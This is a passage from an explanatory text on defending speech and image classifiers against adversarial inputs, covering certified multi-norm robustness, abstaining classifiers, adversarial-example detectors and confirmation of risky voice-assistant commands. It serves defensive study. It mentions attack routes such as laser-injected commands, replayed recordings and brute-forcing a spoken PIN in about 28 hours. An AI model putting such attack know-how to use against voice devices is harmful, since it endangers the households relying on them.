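A guarantee based on one measure of a perturbation's size may give little protection under another. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019), Croce and Hein showed that networks proven robust under one norm had no useful guarantee under others. They then trained image networks with guarantees for all norms from $\ell_1$ to $\ell_\infty$.

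The earlier model with 100 inputs shows why two guarantees can be enough. Suppose a linear model provably resists $\ell_\infty$ changes of 0.1 and $\ell_1$ changes of 2. It must then also resist any weighted average of two such changes, because its score after the average is the same average of the two scores. These mixtures include every $\ell_2$ change up to

$$\sqrt{0.1 \times 2} \approx 0.447$$

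The two original sets alone contain every $\ell_2$ change only up to size 0.2. Many neural networks, though not linear overall, consist of linear pieces, and Croce and Hein used this to extend the argument to them.

For speech, such a proof would cover the faint hiss and the click together if both limits were large enough. It still wouldn't cover small shifts in timing or pitch.

### Refusing instead of guessing

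Cohen and colleagues' procedure for smoothed classifiers abstains when the vote among noisy copies of an input is too close. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 noisy copies per image and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause abstentions by making the vote close, even with a change inside the guaranteed radius.

Refusal also makes a much broader guarantee possible. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows the attacker to submit any input. Its method needs labeled training examples and a batch of unlabeled test inputs, which may include the attacks. It trains a classifier, then searches for another rule that matches the classifier on the training data but differs from it on many of the test inputs. It refuses the inputs on which the two differ and repeats the search until no such rule remains.

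The correct rule is one of the candidates, so if the classifier were wrong on many of the inputs it still accepted, the search would find the correct rule and the classifier would refuse those inputs. It still accepts most ordinary inputs, because rules that agree on the training data usually agree on similar data too.

Suppose a system tells "off" from "on" by checking whether a single number is below a threshold. In training, every "off" was below 2 and every "on" was above 3. Any threshold between 2 and 3 fits this data, but some of these thresholds classify a test input of 2.5 as "off" and others as "on", so the system refuses it. All of them classify 9 as "on", so the system accepts it, although the training data contained nothing like 9.

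That second answer is right only if the true rule is a threshold. The guarantee depends on an assumption about the rule instead of one about the attacker. With $n$ training examples and as many test inputs, both the error rate and the refusal rate on ordinary inputs are at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ measures how flexible the set of candidate rules is. Large neural networks are so flexible that the bound would probably be useless for a modern speech recognizer.

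The limit on refusals applies only to inputs like those in training. If a user moves to a noisier house or catches a cold, the system may refuse many genuine commands. It also needs a batch of inputs before it can decide which to refuse, but a voice assistant has to respond within a second or so.

### Teaching a model to be unsure

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, used refusal without such a guarantee. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the correct label to attacked images. Their version teaches it to become less confident as the change grows. For a change $\delta$ and a limit $\varepsilon$, the training target gives the correct label a weight of

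$$\lambda = \Big(1 - \min\big(1, \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty/\varepsilon\big)\Big)^{10}$$

and spreads the rest evenly over all labels. With ten labels, a change at a tenth of the limit has a target probability of about 41% for the correct label. At half the limit, the target is almost exactly 10% for every label.

The system then refuses any image on which its confidence is low. The threshold is set to reject at most 1% of the clean images it classifies correctly. The hope is that confidence stays low for changes beyond the limit, which ordinary adversarial training does not cover. In tests on images, a network trained this way only on $\ell_\infty$ changes resisted larger changes and changes in other norms better than a network with ordinary adversarial training, even when the attacker tried to maximize the network's confidence.

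A voice assistant could use the same idea to ask the user to repeat a command it is unsure about. This wouldn't help against commands sent by laser or replayed from a recording, because the recognizer can transcribe those correctly and confidently.

### Do detectors cope better with unknown attacks?

A detector doesn't have to recover the user's words, but for attacks of limited size that advantage may be small in principle. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that a system that either refuses or correctly classifies every input changed by up to $\varepsilon$ can be used to build one that correctly classifies every input changed by up to $\varepsilon/2$ without refusing.

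The second system searches all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of the one it receives for one that the detector accepts, then returns that input's label. The clean original lies within that distance, so the search always succeeds. Anything it finds is within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so the label is correct. The search could take impossibly long, so the proof doesn't provide a practical defense. But it does give a reason to be suspicious when a detector appears far more robust than any known classifier.

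Samizade, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition*, trained a network to detect Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on spoken sentences and a black-box attack that alters one-word commands by trial and error. The table compares their results with those of three image detectors tested by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *FeatureLens*. Half the inputs in each test were clean, so guessing would score about 50%.

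| Detector | Accuracy, known attack | Accuracy, unknown attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, trained on the white-box attack | 99.3% | 82.1% |
| Speech, trained on the black-box attack | 98.4% | 48.8% |
| Images, FeatureLens | 99.5–99.9% | 92.4–98.1% |
| Images, HSGL | 98.1–98.9% | 84.4–85.7% |
| Images, Attack as Detection | 90.0–91.8% | 82.6–84.4% |

The ranges for images cover detectors trained on each of four attacks, with accuracy under unknown attacks averaged over several tests.

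A speech detector built by Samizade and colleagues did no better than guessing on the attack it hadn't trained on. The difference between attacks may not be the only cause, because the two sets of recordings also differed in length, source and target recognizer. When trained on both attacks, the detector was at least 95.5% accurate on each, but the researchers had no third attack to test it on.

FeatureLens did much better. It computes 51 simple statistics of an image, such as how much fine detail it contains, and gives them to a small classifier. However, three of the four attacks it was tested on were familiar gradient-based ones, and the published tests don't include an attacker who tries to keep the 51 statistics normal. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) goes further by deriving guarantees for an image detector that rounds pixels to prime numbers using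 a secret key. Those guarantees again assume a limit on how much each pixel changes.

*Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks* describes a harder test on speech. The researchers trained a network on FGSM and PGD attacks against speaker recognition and left Carlini and Wagner's method out of the training. In tests of whether two recordings contained the same attack, the network's equal error rate was 8% to 13% for known attacks and 37% to 44% for unknown ones.

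They also tested it on picking out recordings with an unknown attack. The equal error rate was 19% when every recording contained some attack, but 37% when some were clean. The second case applies to a real assistant, since nearly all the speech it receives is clean.

So detectors don't reliably avoid the problem Liu and colleagues described for complete defenses. They have a clearer advantage against attacks through a new entry point, where they can use evidence that isn't in the transcript, such as the difference between microphones that Sugawara and colleagues suggested checking.

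### Confirming a risky command

False alarms limit how often a voice assistant can refuse commands. Suppose a household gives 20 commands a day, and a detector catches 98% of attacks but also flags 2% of legitimate commands. The household would get a false alarm about every two and a half days. If one command in 100,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 2,000 would be real, and people would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

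The rate can be far worse on unfamiliar audio. The network from the FGSM and PGD experiment labeled only 31% of clean recordings as clean after it was adapted to speech recognition.

An assistant can reduce the cost by asking for confirmation instead of refusing outright. If $q$ is the chance that a command is false, $H$ is the harm it would do and $c$ is the cost of asking, the assistant should ask when

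$$q \times H > c$$

Suppose asking the user to confirm a command does one unit of harm, in annoyance. Wrongly switching off a light might do two units, so the assistant should ask only if the command is more likely false than not. Wrongly unlocking the front door might do 100,000 units, so it should ask even if the chance that the command is false is just over one in 100,000. In practice, the assistant should always ask before unlocking the door, whether or not a detector raises an alarm. This rule also protects against unknown attacks, because it depends on what the command would do and not on how the attacker produced it.

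The confirmation has to use something the attacker doesn't control. An attacker who can inject "unlock the front door" by laser can also inject "yes". A spoken PIN is better, but someone could record it and play it back. An attacker who can silently try a four-digit PIN every ten seconds could try all 10,000 in about 28 hours, so the device should lock after a few wrong attempts. A tap on the owner's phone avoids both replay and guessing, as long as the attacker doesn't control the phone and the owner doesn't approve requests out of habit.

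Confirmation can also help a user recover a command that an attacker has altered. If the user asks the assistant to turn off the light and it responds "Unlock the front door?", the user can say no and repeat the request. This fails if the attack continues, or if it prevents the recognizer from detecting any command, so that there is nothing to confirm. The user then needs another way to control the device, such as a light switch or a door key. Someone who relies on voice control because of a disability may not have those alternatives, and refusing a command can itself be a serious failure.
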